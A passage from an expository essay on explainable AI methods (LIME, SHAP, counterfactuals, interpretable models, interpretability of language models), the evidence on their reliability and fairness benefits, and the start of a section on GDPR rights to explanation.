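| Local surrogate models, such as LIME | The applicant's details and the ability to run the model | Scores many altered applications and fits a simple model to the results | A short list of inputs with weights |
| Shapley-value attribution, such as SHAP | The same, plus other applicants' records for comparison | Adds inputs one at a time in different orders and averages the changes in the score | A share of the score for each input |
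| Counterfactual explanations | The same as LIME, plus a measure of how large a change is | Searches for a small change that reverses the decision | A statement of what would have had to differ |
| Interpretable models | Training data and a limit on complexity | Fits a model that people can read | The decision rule itself |

LIME and SHAP both produce feature attributions, which give each input a share of the credit for one prediction.

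### Local surrogate models

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It is a form of the model induction that DARPA funded. To explain how a model classified a text, LIME deletes random sets of words and records the model's output for each altered version. For a photograph, it greys out random patches. It then fits a linear model *g* to the black box *f* by minimising

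Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

over all the altered versions *z*. The weight π(z) shrinks as *z* becomes less like the original, so the linear model has to match the black box most closely near the case in question. The analyst also limits the number of inputs in *g*, perhaps to ten words, so that people can read the result.

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It was 94% accurate on messages held back from training. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier would probably have failed on messages from other sources, a problem that its measured accuracy did not show.

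A linear model may fit badly if the black box behaves irregularly even among very similar cases. The analyst can measure the fit and report it alongside the explanation. The way LIME alters its inputs also prevents it from explaining some behaviour. For example, if a model labels every sepia photograph "retro", greying out patches will not reveal the reason.

### Shapley values

LIME's designers chose its weights by judgement. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) instead sets out conditions that attributions should meet. The attributions must add up to the difference between this applicant's score and the average score. The attribution for an absent input must be zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes more, whatever the other inputs are, its attribution must not fall. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of attributions, the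 Shapley values, meets all these conditions. Game theorists had devised Shapley values in the 1950s to divide a group's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee's method for estimating them is called SHAP.

Suppose a model uses only income and debt, and its average score is 50. An analyst fixes income at the applicant's own value, fills in debt from other people's records, and gets an average of 70. With only debt fixed, the average is 40. With both fixed, the score is 80. The analyst then works out how much each input changes the score in each order:

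| Order | Change from income | Change from debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 70 − 50 = +20 | 80 − 70 = +10 |
| Debt first | 80 − 40 = +40 | 40 − 50 = −10 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | +30 | 0 |

Income receives all 30 points and debt receives none, although debt changes the score in both orders. Perhaps large debts are a bad sign in general but a good sign among people with high incomes, because other lenders have already been willing to lend to them. An input that the model uses can therefore have a Shapley value of zero because its effects cancel out. The applicant also can't use the value to predict what would happen if they paid off the debt, because the calculation compares their debt with other people's debts rather than with a smaller debt of their own.

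*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) quotes a study of clinical trials in which researchers made this mistake by taking Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival results.

With *n* inputs, the attribution for input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every set *S* of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the average score when only those inputs are fixed. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. A model with 20 inputs has 524,288 such sets for each input, so the software usually works from a sample of them. It also fills in the missing inputs from a sample of records, often about 100.

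Filling in inputs from other people's records can produce impossible applicants, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job. The analyst could use only realistic combinations, but then an input the model never uses may receive credit because it is correlated with one the model does use. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) cites earlier work that described this as a choice between being "true to the model or true to the data" and argued that neither is always right. For the lender, the choice could determine whether an attribution shows the applicant's postcode as a reason for a refusal.

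### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose telling people what different circumstances would have changed the decision. In their example, a lender tells an applicant who earns £30,000 that it would have approved the loan if their income had been £45,000. The lender does not have to describe the model's internal workings, which might involve millions of variables.

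Several counterfactuals can be true of the same refusal. The applicant might also have got the loan with £4,000 less debt, or with two more years in the same job. To find the smallest change, the lender needs a way to compare pounds of income with years of employment, and philosophers have long disagreed about how to measure such differences. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest offering several varied counterfactuals, chosen partly according to what the person can change. Choosing them this way matters for recourse, a person's practical ability to change an unfavourable decision. A 19-year-old can't act on being told that the lender would have approved a 40-year-old. Changing one factor can also change another, since moving to a better-paid job raises the applicant's income but resets their years in the job.

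Counterfactuals are easy to check because anyone with access to the model can run it on the altered application. But each counterfactual applies only to one applicant and the current model. If the applicant spends a year paying off debt and the lender retrains its model in the meantime, paying off the debt may no longer be enough to get the loan.

### Rule lists, scorecards and additive models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example of an interpretable model fitted to the Broward County data from the COMPAS dispute. An algorithm called CORELS searches for the list of rules that minimises

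share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only when the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. The resulting three-rule model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. For everyone else, it predicts no arrest.

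Rudin reports that these three rules have true and false positive rates similar to those of COMPAS, which requires more than 130 pieces of information. If staff entered 1% of those items wrongly, about 73% of defendants would have at least one mistake in their records. Anyone who reads the rules can also see that one of them uses sex, and can object to it.

In a scorecard that Rudin describes, a person gets one point for being 18 to 24 and another for having at least two prior arrests, and loses a point for being 40 or older. Two points correspond to a 73.1% risk of arrest within three years of release. Additive models are more flexible and use a separate curve for each input. A lender could plot the curve for debt to see where the score starts to fall. In a purely additive model, debt would have changed the score by the same amount in both orders of the Shapley example, so its effects could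 not have cancelled out.

### Explaining a language model

These methods suit a model with twenty named inputs better than a language model, which has billions of weights and can produce any text. Researchers therefore also examine activations, the numbers a language model computes as it processes a text. A single activation rarely corresponds to one idea, because the model represents many ideas with overlapping combinations of activations.

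A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to separate these combinations. It converts the activations into a much longer list of numbers, called features, and then reconstructs the original activations from that list. Its training penalises errors in the reconstruction and the number of features in use, so only a few features are active for any one text. A researcher reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and gives it a label, such as "missed payments". The label is a guess until the researcher raises or lowers the feature's value and checks that the model's answers change as expected. Since the reconstruction is never perfect, the features leave out part of what the model computes.

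Researchers can also trace a computation from one layer of the model to the next by changing an internal value and measuring the effect on later values and on the answer. If a lender's chatbot advised against a loan, a trace might show that the applicant's surname had activated a feature for a nationality, which made a refusal more likely. DARPA now wants this kind of causal evidence. But Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, note that such a detailed account of a model may itself be complex, so it is more useful to a developer than to an applicant.

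The easiest method is to ask the language model for its reasons, or to read the reasoning it writes before it answers. Anyone can follow this text, but the model generates it like any other text, so it may not describe what determined the answer. The lender could test this by submitting the same application under two names. If the recommendation changes but the stated reasoning mentions only income both times, it has left out the cause of the difference.

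Afroogh and colleagues conclude from earlier research that a model's stated reasoning often fails to reflect how it reached its answer. Their figures are less direct evidence of this. In one study they cite, GPT-4 gave incorrect reasons in 25% of its explanations for correct verdicts on the reliability of news claims. But a model can faithfully report a false belief it relied on, or give a correct reason that played no part in its answer. GPT-4 is also several generations old. Newer models may well give better reasons, but that would not establish that the models used those reasons.

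### Why faithfulness is hard to measure

Nobody knows the correct explanation of a real black-box model, so researchers usually cannot check explanations for correctness directly. Instead, they look for signs of unreliability, such as methods that give conflicting explanations or results that change between runs.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 of them had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One interviewee had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. The researchers then compared six attribution methods in pairs. On a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. The results depended heavily on the type of data. For photographs, the correlation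 between rankings was 0.90 for LIME and SHAP but 0.001 for Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad.

Two methods can give conflicting explanations without either being wrong, because they calculate different things. The more practical problem is that users don't know how to choose between them. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations, 86% of responses indicated that they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

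A single method can also give different explanations of the same decision. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, reran SHAP on the same model and the same people, changing the sample of records used to fill in missing inputs. On a credit dataset of 45,000 records, the most important input differed in 42.9% of the pairs of runs. In one example from another dataset, the first run attributed a refusal mainly to the size of the loan, existing credit lines and the length of the loan, and the second to savings, the current account and credit history. Applicants acting on these two explanations would do quite different things.

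The 42.9% figure comes from one type of neural network and samples of 100 records, and results elsewhere were much better. On two smaller datasets, the same input ranked first in 96 to 97% of runs, compared with 70% on the large one. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found SHAP perfectly stable on two datasets. But stability doesn't guarantee that an explanation matches the one based on all the records. When Hwang and colleagues replaced the random records with summaries of similar records, SHAP became much more consistent, but what it measured changed slightly. In 78 to 90% of comparisons on the large credit dataset, its top three inputs differed from those based on all the records by more than the researchers' threshold.

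Another test checks whether an explanation depends on the model. A saliency map highlights the parts of a photograph that mattered most to a network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed replacing the network's trained weights with random ones, which removes everything it has learned. The map should then change a great deal. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, lists Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM among the methods that failed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the result depends on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed its test on pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the correct label. A failure on one task is a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that a method is useless.

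*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compared explanations of different models that perform about equally well, and checked whether the explanations matched how the models responded to changes in their inputs. About 14% of the pairs it could test failed, with similar results for LIME and SHAP. On a wine dataset, LIME picked the same top input for all 27 models in nearly every case, although the models came from two families. The models may really have agreed, but SHAP found differences between some of them, so LIME may have missed real variation.

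Bilodeau and colleagues proved a more fundamental limit on methods such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, whose attributions add up to the difference between a prediction and a baseline. Suppose a model uses only income, and gives a score of 50 at the baseline income of £20,000 and 80 at the applicant's £30,000. Income must then receive 30 points. If the score rises steadily between the two incomes, earning a little more would probably help the applicant, but if it rises to 90 at £27,000 and then falls to 80, earning more would probably hurt. The attribution is 30 either way, so the applicant cannot tell from it which case applies.

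Bilodeau and colleagues showed that, for neural networks and other flexible models, such attributions cannot guarantee better results than random guessing on questions like this one unless the analyst can assume more about the model. This is a worst-case result and does not apply to simple linear models, but the attributions also performed poorly on average in their experiments on eight standard datasets. They recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model many times to answer it. For example, the lender can enter a higher income to see whether it would help, which is also how it would check a counterfactual.

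### Whether to explain black boxes at all

Rudin, who helped develop some of the interpretable models described above, argues that organisations should not use black boxes for high-stakes decisions, even with explanations. If an explanation matched the black box in every case, it could replace the black box. A separate explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and users can't tell which. Even an explanation that predicts every output may rely on different inputs from the black box. Rudin therefore criticises ProPublica, which used race as an input in a model fitted to COMPAS scores and inferred that COMPAS itself depended on race. COMPAS may have used only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. This objection doesn't affect ProPublica's finding that error rates differed between black and white defendants, because that finding required no model of how COMPAS works.

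Rudin also disputes that black boxes are more accurate on data with meaningful inputs. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained far more from understanding the results, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions. An interpretable model also makes it easier to consider facts outside the data. For example, COMPAS does not include the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge who could read the model would know to consider that factor separately.

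An explanation of a single decision, such as "You would have got the loan with an income of £45,000", can be exactly true of a black box without replacing it, so the argument that explanations must be wrong is too strong here. Such an explanation is still incomplete. Rudin's better objection is that the smallest useful change differs between people and may depend on facts the lender doesn't have.

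The evidence on accuracy is also narrower than the conclusion, because it comes mainly from tables of data. Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages for images, although she thinks some interpretability is possible there too. A list of three rules also could not do what a chatbot does. Even where a readable model is available, it doesn't guarantee good decisions. Krishna and colleagues cite a study in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at noticing and correcting the models' mistakes.

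Rudin's strongest proposal is to ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker one would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. The weaker proposal seems the better place to start, because it does not assume in advance whether an interpretable model can match the black box. A lender, for example, would have to try a scorecard and publish the difference in accuracy. An applicant or regulator could then judge whether the extra accuracy justified losing a readable rule.

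Afroogh and colleagues agree with Rudin that post hoc explanations mislead users, but are more willing to accept black-box models. They argue that no explanation of a complex model can be both faithful to it and simple enough for users to understand. They want experts to verify a system's outputs instead, much as doctors relied on trials of paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it works. They would still have developers use XAI tools to find faults, and would continue research into how models work internally.

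Verification is probably a better basis than explanation for deciding whether to use a system that can be tested against real outcomes. It is harder for loans, because a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Ordinary testing can also miss serious faults, as it did with the 94% accurate text classifier. More realistic tests would probably have exposed that fault eventually, but the developers could also see from LIME's explanations what to fix. Nor can a refused applicant learn from verification what to change.

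### Tests with people

In 2017, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim distinguished three levels of evaluation for explanations. In an application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do their real task. For example, loan officers might decide on real applications. In a human-grounded evaluation, people, often members of the public, do a simpler task, such as predicting a model's output from its explanation. A functionally grounded evaluation involves no people and calculates a measure such as stability. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026) associates the three levels with usefulness, human understanding and fidelity to the model, respectively. Most of the tests of SHAP and LIME above are functionally grounded, so they cannot show whether an explanation helps anyone.

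Few papers go beyond this level, though the best-known figure probably understates how many do. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* found human evaluations in 128 of 18,254 papers, or 0.7%. But it checked only the 253 papers whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "human experiment" and "user evaluation". The list omitted the common phrase "user study", so the search could miss papers whose abstracts used it. The total also includes papers that were not meant to explain anything to ordinary users. An earlier survey it cites examined 300 papers from leading conferences and found that one in five had evaluated its method with users.

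Some of the 128 studies were also weak. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and many recruited students to judge tools intended for specialists. Some only asked participants whether they found the method explainable. Such answers are poor evidence. Afroogh and colleagues cite research in which people trusted placebo explanations, which contained no useful information, about as much as real ones.

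Studies that measure what people do with explanations have had mixed results. Ribeiro and colleagues found that non-experts could use LIME to pick the classifier that would work better on new data, and to improve a bad one by removing misleading words. Afroogh and colleagues describe less encouraging results. Explanations from language models made users rely more on the models' answers, whether right or wrong. In a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, a biased AI system with explanations reduced diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations did not help the clinicians recognise the bias that caused the errors.

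The difference may be partly because LIME's users could see that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism. Explanations may help people most when a model's reason is obviously absurd. The explanation "Existing debts counted most" would seem reasonable to a loan officer whether the score was right or wrong. The lender could test whether explanations help its loan officers by having them review past loans with known outcomes. Half would see only the score, half would also see an explanation, and the lender would compare how often each group correctly overruled the model.

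## Whether explanations help to find or correct unfairness

An explanation could help loan officers overrule the model more accurately without making their decisions fairer, since they might catch most of the errors in one group and few in another. Papers on XAI still often list fairness among its benefits. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2024) collects these claims and examines whether the methods can provide the claimed benefits.

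### Seven claims from 175 articles

Deck and colleagues searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and a preprint server for articles from 2016 onwards that combined words for explanation, fairness and AI. By September 2022 they had 1,003 records. They read the abstracts, then the full texts, and kept 122 articles. They then checked the references in these articles, and later papers that cited them, which brought the total to 175. They labelled each claim about explanations and fairness as specifically as they could, then merged similar labels until every claim belonged to one of seven types. In the table, "formal" fairness means fairness according to a mathematical measure.

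| Supposed benefit | Claim | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness in general | XAI helps to achieve fairness, of no specified kind | People can understand a system that is still unfair |
| Revealing unfairness | XAI lets people report whether a system is formally fair | A model can ignore a protected attribute and still produce unequal outcomes |
| Revealing unfairness | XAI lets people find the sources of formal unfairness | The answer depends on the definition of fairness |
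| Correcting unfairness | XAI lets people reduce formal unfairness | Removing group differences can harm the disadvantaged group |
| Correcting unfairness | XAI lets people apply their own ideas of fairness | People may overrule the model in the wrong cases |
| Informing judgement | XAI helps people judge whether a system is fair | Explanations may omit what people need to know |
| Improving impressions | XAI makes people see a system as fairer | An unfair system can seem fair |

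Explanations are neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness, although one survey that Deck and colleagues quote describes explainability as the capacity to "reach and guarantee fairness". ProPublica found unequal error rates in COMPAS without any explanation of how the score worked. Rudin's three-rule model is easy to read, but one of its rules treats men and women differently.

The survey may make researchers seem more confident than they are. Deck and colleagues took most claims from introductions, discussions and conclusions, where researchers tend to write more boldly than in their results. They also left out articles that were too vague about the link between explanations and fairness to contain a claim.

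### A model that ignores ethnicity

Many of the articles use explanations to check whether a model relies on a protected attribute. Suppose our lender has 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. Its model does not use ethnicity, and it approves everyone in postcode 1 and refuses everyone in postcode 2.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Live in postcode 1 (approved) | 80 | 20 |
| Live in postcode 2 (refused) | 20 | 80 |
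| Approval rate | 80% | 20% |

If an analyst changed each applicant's recorded ethnicity and left the postcode alone, none of the 200 decisions would change. A feature attribution faithful to the model would give ethnicity no importance. One article that Deck and colleagues quote calls an algorithm fair if it does not explicitly use protected attributes. This lender would pass that test, even though group B's approval rate is a quarter of group A's.

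The postcode is a proxy variable, so the model can produce this gap without using ethnicity. Some of the articles nevertheless treat a low attribution for a protected attribute as a guarantee of demographic parity. Even without such an obvious proxy, approval rates can differ because the groups have different amounts of debt.

The attribution would still be useful, because it would assign all the importance to the postcode. Someone who knew where the two groups live could then suspect a problem. But the approval rates show the gap directly, and the lender can calculate them without any explanation, although they don't show which input causes the gap.

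An analyst can investigate the cause by explaining the gap instead of the individual scores. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, describe a way to do this. The analyst shuffles one input at random among the applicants, runs the model again and recalculates the gap. After *K* shuffles, the contribution of input *j* is

contribution of j = S − (1/K) × (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_K)

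where *S* is the original gap and S₁ to S_K are the gaps after each shuffle. In the example, *S* is 60 percentage points. Half of all applicants live in postcode 1, so shuffling the postcodes gives each group an average approval rate of 50%. The average gap falls to zero, and the postcode's contribution is the full 60 points. Shuffling the ethnicity input changes nothing, as long as the analyst keeps a separate record of each applicant's real group.

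The method works less well with two proxies. Suppose everyone in postcode 1, and nobody else, uses a particular bank branch, and the model approves anyone who meets either condition. Shuffling only the postcodes would then reduce the gap from 60 to 30 points, because the model would still approve everyone who lives in postcode 1 based on their branch. An analyst who stopped there would underestimate how much of the gap comes from where people live.

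The analyst must also choose which gap to explain. The lender might argue that people in postcode 2 default more often, so the gap that matters is in error rates rather than approval rates. No explanation method can settle that argument. Deck and colleagues found that many articles don't acknowledge the choice, and treat any use of a protected attribute as unfair without giving a reason.

### When a protected attribute makes a system fairer

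Some of the articles also use explanations to correct a model. One method uses LIME to check whether a classifier relies on protected attributes. If it does, the method trains versions of the classifier without those attributes and combines their outputs. The method would find nothing to remove in the postcode example. In other cases, removing a protected attribute could make the model less fair.

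Deck and colleagues give the example of predicting success at college from a standardised test that some students can afford to retake. Suppose retakes and coaching raise the scores of group A by 50 points without preparing them any better for college, while students in group B take the test once. With a single cut-off of 600, the college admits a group A student who would have scored 560 without this help, and rejects a group B student who scored 590. A model that is given each student's group can correct for the 50 points. Feature attribution would show that this model uses a protected attribute, which might look like discrimination, while a model that ignored group and applied the single cut-off would look fair, even though it led the college to reject the better-prepared student.

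If the college knew who had retaken the test or paid for coaching, it could correct for that directly without using group membership, but it often won't have this information. In lending, the law may also rule out a correction based on group membership. US lenders cannot consider gender when they decide on loans, as Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*.

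The same problem arises in hate speech detection, because abusive language differs by the group it targets. A detector that has to ignore these differences may mostly learn the patterns common in abuse of the largest group and miss more abuse of other groups.

Other methods correct a model by adding a fairness requirement to its training. For example, an algorithm can search for an accurate list of rules whose approval rates differ between groups by no more than a set amount. The requirement reduces the gap, and the readable rules mainly let people check how the model met it. Such a method is evidence that fairness and interpretability are compatible, but much weaker evidence that explanations reduce unfairness.

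### How explanations affect impressions of fairness

Most early experiments asked people how fair a system seemed (its perceived fairness). Measured fairness is instead calculated from the system's decisions, for example as the difference in approval rates between groups.

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, ran three experiments with invented cases from five settings: a personal loan, a promotion at work, a car insurance premium, an overbooked flight and a frozen bank account. Every case ended badly for the person concerned. Participants saw explanations in four styles. For a refused loan, these might state how much each input counted, describe what changes would have altered the decision, present a similar past applicant, or give the refusal rates for people of the same age or occupation. The style affected participants' judgements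 mainly when they could compare several styles. When they saw only one, the setting had more influence. Binns and colleagues concluded that there may be no best way to explain such decisions.

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (*Explaining Models*, 2019) criticised this study because its explanations did not come from a real model and did not all describe the same cases. They generated explanations in the same four styles from models that predicted reoffending from the COMPAS data, and showed them to more than 160 online workers. One model learned from the original data, and another from data that an algorithm had altered to reduce racial bias. Changing a defendant's race reversed the first model's prediction in 23 cases, all very close to the decision threshold. The researchers could therefore check whether participants noticed both bias throughout the model and unequal treatment in particular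 cases.

According to Goyal and colleagues' summary, explanations of individual cases helped participants notice inconsistent treatment, while descriptions of the whole model made them more confident that they understood it and more inclined to see it as fair. Their existing views about algorithms and the use of race also affected their judgements. The study is stronger than the earlier one because the researchers had two models to compare. But they judged the second model less biased because its weight for race had changed from 0.177 to −0.036, and as the postcode example shows, a weight near zero doesn't guarantee similar outcomes.

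People can also approve of an explanation without changing their view of the decision process. *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021) reports a pilot experiment in which the type of explanation more clearly affected how fairly participants felt the decision had been communicated than how fair they found the process. Participants who knew more about AI tended to rate the system as fairer. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes earlier research in which explanations narrowed the gap in perceived fairness between automated and human decisions.

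These ratings do not establish that a system is fair. Deck and colleagues cite one study in which people's ratings depended mostly on whether the outcome was favourable, and another in which explanations raised ratings even when the scenario presented the model as unfair. They argue that explanations should aim for appropriate perceptions, so that people consider a system fair only if it is. A lender could raise its ratings by approving more loans, or perhaps by explaining its refusals, without making its decisions fairer.

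### What people do with the explanations

A model's perceived fairness can change while its decisions stay the same. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) showed this in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They had 600 people each read 14 short biographies and decide whether each biography's subject was a professor or a teacher. Everyone saw the same AI recommendations. One group saw no explanations, a second saw highlighted words relevant to the job, such as "research", and a third saw highlighted words associated with gender, such as "husband". The highlights came from two real models, and the researchers chose biographies on which the models agreed.

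Participants rated the model that used job-related words at 3.53 out of 5 for fairness and the one that used gendered words at 2.54, although the two models made identical recommendations. Participants who gave the lowest ratings overruled 52% of the recommendations, compared with 31% among those who gave the highest. But explanations did not make participants better at choosing which recommendations to overrule. Accuracy was 59.5% without explanations, 56.9% with job-related words and 58.0% with gendered words, and the differences were not statistically significant.

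Even so, the gendered words made the decisions fairer by one measure. Without explanations, participants mistook 41.3% of the women professors for teachers, but only 21.9% of the men. The gendered words cut this gap from about 19 percentage points to about 10, but it grew with the job-related words.

The choice of biographies explains how fairness could improve without accuracy improving. The model classified six women as teachers, but three of them were professors. Someone who suspected sexism and overruled all six classifications would correct three errors and make three new ones. Their accuracy would be unchanged, but they would no longer mistake any of these professors for teachers. All the model's errors in the experiment followed gender stereotypes, so overruling it out of suspicion tended to reduce the gap. If a model's errors went in both directions, the same suspicion might not help.

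Three of the four researchers who wrote the survey of claims also ran this experiment, so the two are not independent. However, Goyal and colleagues reached a similarly sceptical conclusion using a task much closer to the postcode example. They gave 350 people advice from a biased model and asked them to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time. In each set of ten applicants, the model predicted that three of the five men would repay on time, but only two of the five women. Some participants saw the applicant's gender, which the model used directly. Others saw the applicant's university instead, and the model rated applicants from women's colleges lower.

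Some participants also saw a chart of how much each input had counted. After the first ten applicants, the researchers told participants that the model favoured men. Some of those who saw universities also learned which ones were women's colleges. The table shows the changes in participants' ratings of the model's fairness, on a five-point scale, and in the share of women they predicted would repay their loans on time.

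| Change | Fairness rating, gender shown | Women accepted, gender shown | Fairness rating, university shown | Women accepted, university shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding explanations | −0.89 | −13 points | No significant change | −7 points |
| Then disclosing the model's bias | No significant change | +8 points | −0.43 | +7 points |
| Then disclosing the bias and the women's colleges | Not tested | Not tested | −0.66 | +10 points |

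People noticed the unfairness when the explanations showed the model using gender, but not when the model used universities, and they accepted fewer women in both cases. Some adopted the model's reasoning and wrote that an applicant from a women's college had not gone to a good college. After learning of the bias, one participant wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

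Disclosing the bias helped people who had explanations, but mostly by undoing the harm the explanations had done. People who received both explanations and disclosures did not treat men and women significantly more equally than people who received neither. On this evidence, a lender that wants equal acceptance rates has little reason to give its loan officers both.

The researchers built the data so that about 60% of men and 40% of women repaid on time. Explanations made participants slightly more accurate, by 4 percentage points when they saw gender and 2 when they saw universities. Part of the fall in women's acceptance therefore reflected the difference in repayment in the data. But when participants saw gender, explanations also made them reject more applicants who would have repaid, so better prediction does not fully explain the effect.

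People may also keep the bias after they stop using the model. Goyal and colleagues cite an experiment on bidding for rental housing in which explanations led people to make less fair decisions, even when they no longer saw the model's predictions or explanations.

In the newest experiment, Daish and colleagues asked 48 people to make parole decisions without help, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias. The average difference between a participant's accuracy for black and white candidates was 26.6 percentage points without help, 16.7 with recommendations and 11.1 with the chart added. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%.

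However, participants made 8 decisions without help, 16 with recommendations and 32 with the chart. Without help, they judged only four black and four white candidates, so one lucky guess changes the accuracy for a group by 25 points. Someone who tossed a coin for every candidate would be unbiased, but would still have average gaps of about 27, 20 and 14 points in the three conditions. These are close to the results, so the chart may have had little or no effect. Daish and colleagues had run a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers made no significant difference, but this calculation gives good reason to doubt that. They also generated the recommendations and charts artificially, and balanced them so that following the AI gave participants no advantage. A better test would use a real model and the same number of decisions in all three conditions.

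### Unequal explanations and unequal recourse

Explanations can be more faithful to a model for some groups than for others, and Deck and colleagues describe research on this problem. Suppose a lender explains its black box with a simpler model that reaches the same decision for 95% of applicants in group A but only 80% in group B. If 900 of 1,000 applicants belong to group A, the simpler model matches the black box for 93.5% of applicants overall, but it reaches a different decision for 45 of the 900 in group A and 20 of the 100 in group B.

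This could happen because a simple model fitted to all applicants will match the black box mainly on the larger group. The lender's decisions might be fair by every measure it uses, yet people in group B would more often receive misleading reasons, and so find it harder to spot mistakes or decide what to change. To detect the problem, the lender has to measure faithfulness separately for each group.

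Recourse can also be harder for one group than for another. The lender might refuse 20% of each group and make errors at the same rate in both, but refused applicants in group A might typically need to pay off £500 of debt to get a loan, and those in group B £4,000. Comparing approval and error rates would not reveal this difference, because those rates measure only the decisions already made.

Researchers often measure the difficulty of recourse by an applicant's distance from the approval threshold. In this example, the lender could get these distances from counterfactual explanations and compare the average for each group. But groups with equal average distances may not find recourse equally hard, because paying off £500 is harder for someone with no savings, and moving to a better-paid job is harder for someone who cares for a relative. The lender would need to know something about applicants'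 lives to choose a sensible measure of difficulty.

### Where explanations are most useful

Explanations are probably most useful for finding an input that everybody agrees the model should not use. When LIME showed that a text classifier relied on the word "Posting", the fault was obvious without a theory of fairness. Similarly, if a hiring tool identified professors partly by the word "husband", its developers could remove the word, look for others that carried the same information, and test the model again.

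Participants in the experiment by Schoeffer and colleagues had a harder task, because they could see that the model used gendered words but still had to guess whether each recommendation was wrong. Explanations look more promising as a tool for developers than as a safeguard for staff who review decisions, perhaps because a developer can correct a fault once for everybody, while a reviewer has to work out how it affects each decision.

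Explanations can also help before anyone trains a model. Deck, Schomäcker and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mapping the Potential of Explainable AI for Fairness Along the AI Lifecycle* that explanations can reveal mislabelled records, missing groups or existing inequalities in the data. However, their definition of XAI covers any information that helps people understand a system, including datasheets and model cards. Some of the benefits therefore come from good documentation and simple statistics, and don't support the claims made for methods such as SHAP.

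Explanations can fail to reveal unfairness that comes from predicting the wrong thing. The US health care algorithm, for example, predicted cost instead of need, and a perfect account of how each input affected predicted cost would not have shown the hospital that this was a mistake. Explanations can also mislead auditors, so an auditor should measure outcomes first and use explanations to investigate any gap between groups.

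Deck and colleagues ask anyone who claims that explanations improve fairness to specify the explanation method, the kind of fairness, how the method would improve it, and who would benefit. "SHAP makes lending fairer" specifies only the method. A lender could claim more precisely that its developers can shuffle each input to find the one that contributes most to the gap in approval rates, and that removing that input will narrow the gap for applicants in group B. If that input is postcode, the lender could test the claim by retraining the model without it and recalculating the approval rates.

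## The legal right to an explanation

Whether the law requires a lender to explain a refusal depends on where the applicant lives. In the European Union, the main rules are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, and the AI Act, which applies only in part so far. The United States has no general right to an explanation of automated decisions, but since the 1970s lenders there have had to give reasons for refusing credit.

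### What the GDPR grants

Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR list what an organisation must tell people when it obtains their data, either from them or from somebody else. Article 15 lets people ask later for a copy of their data and further information. All three articles require organisations to give "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions and to describe the expected consequences.

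Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A lender that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the applicant put their case, have a human intervene, and contest the decision.

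Article 22 does not mention explanations. Recital 71, in the regulation's preamble, says that people should be able "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached", but recitals only help courts interpret a law and do not create duties of their own.

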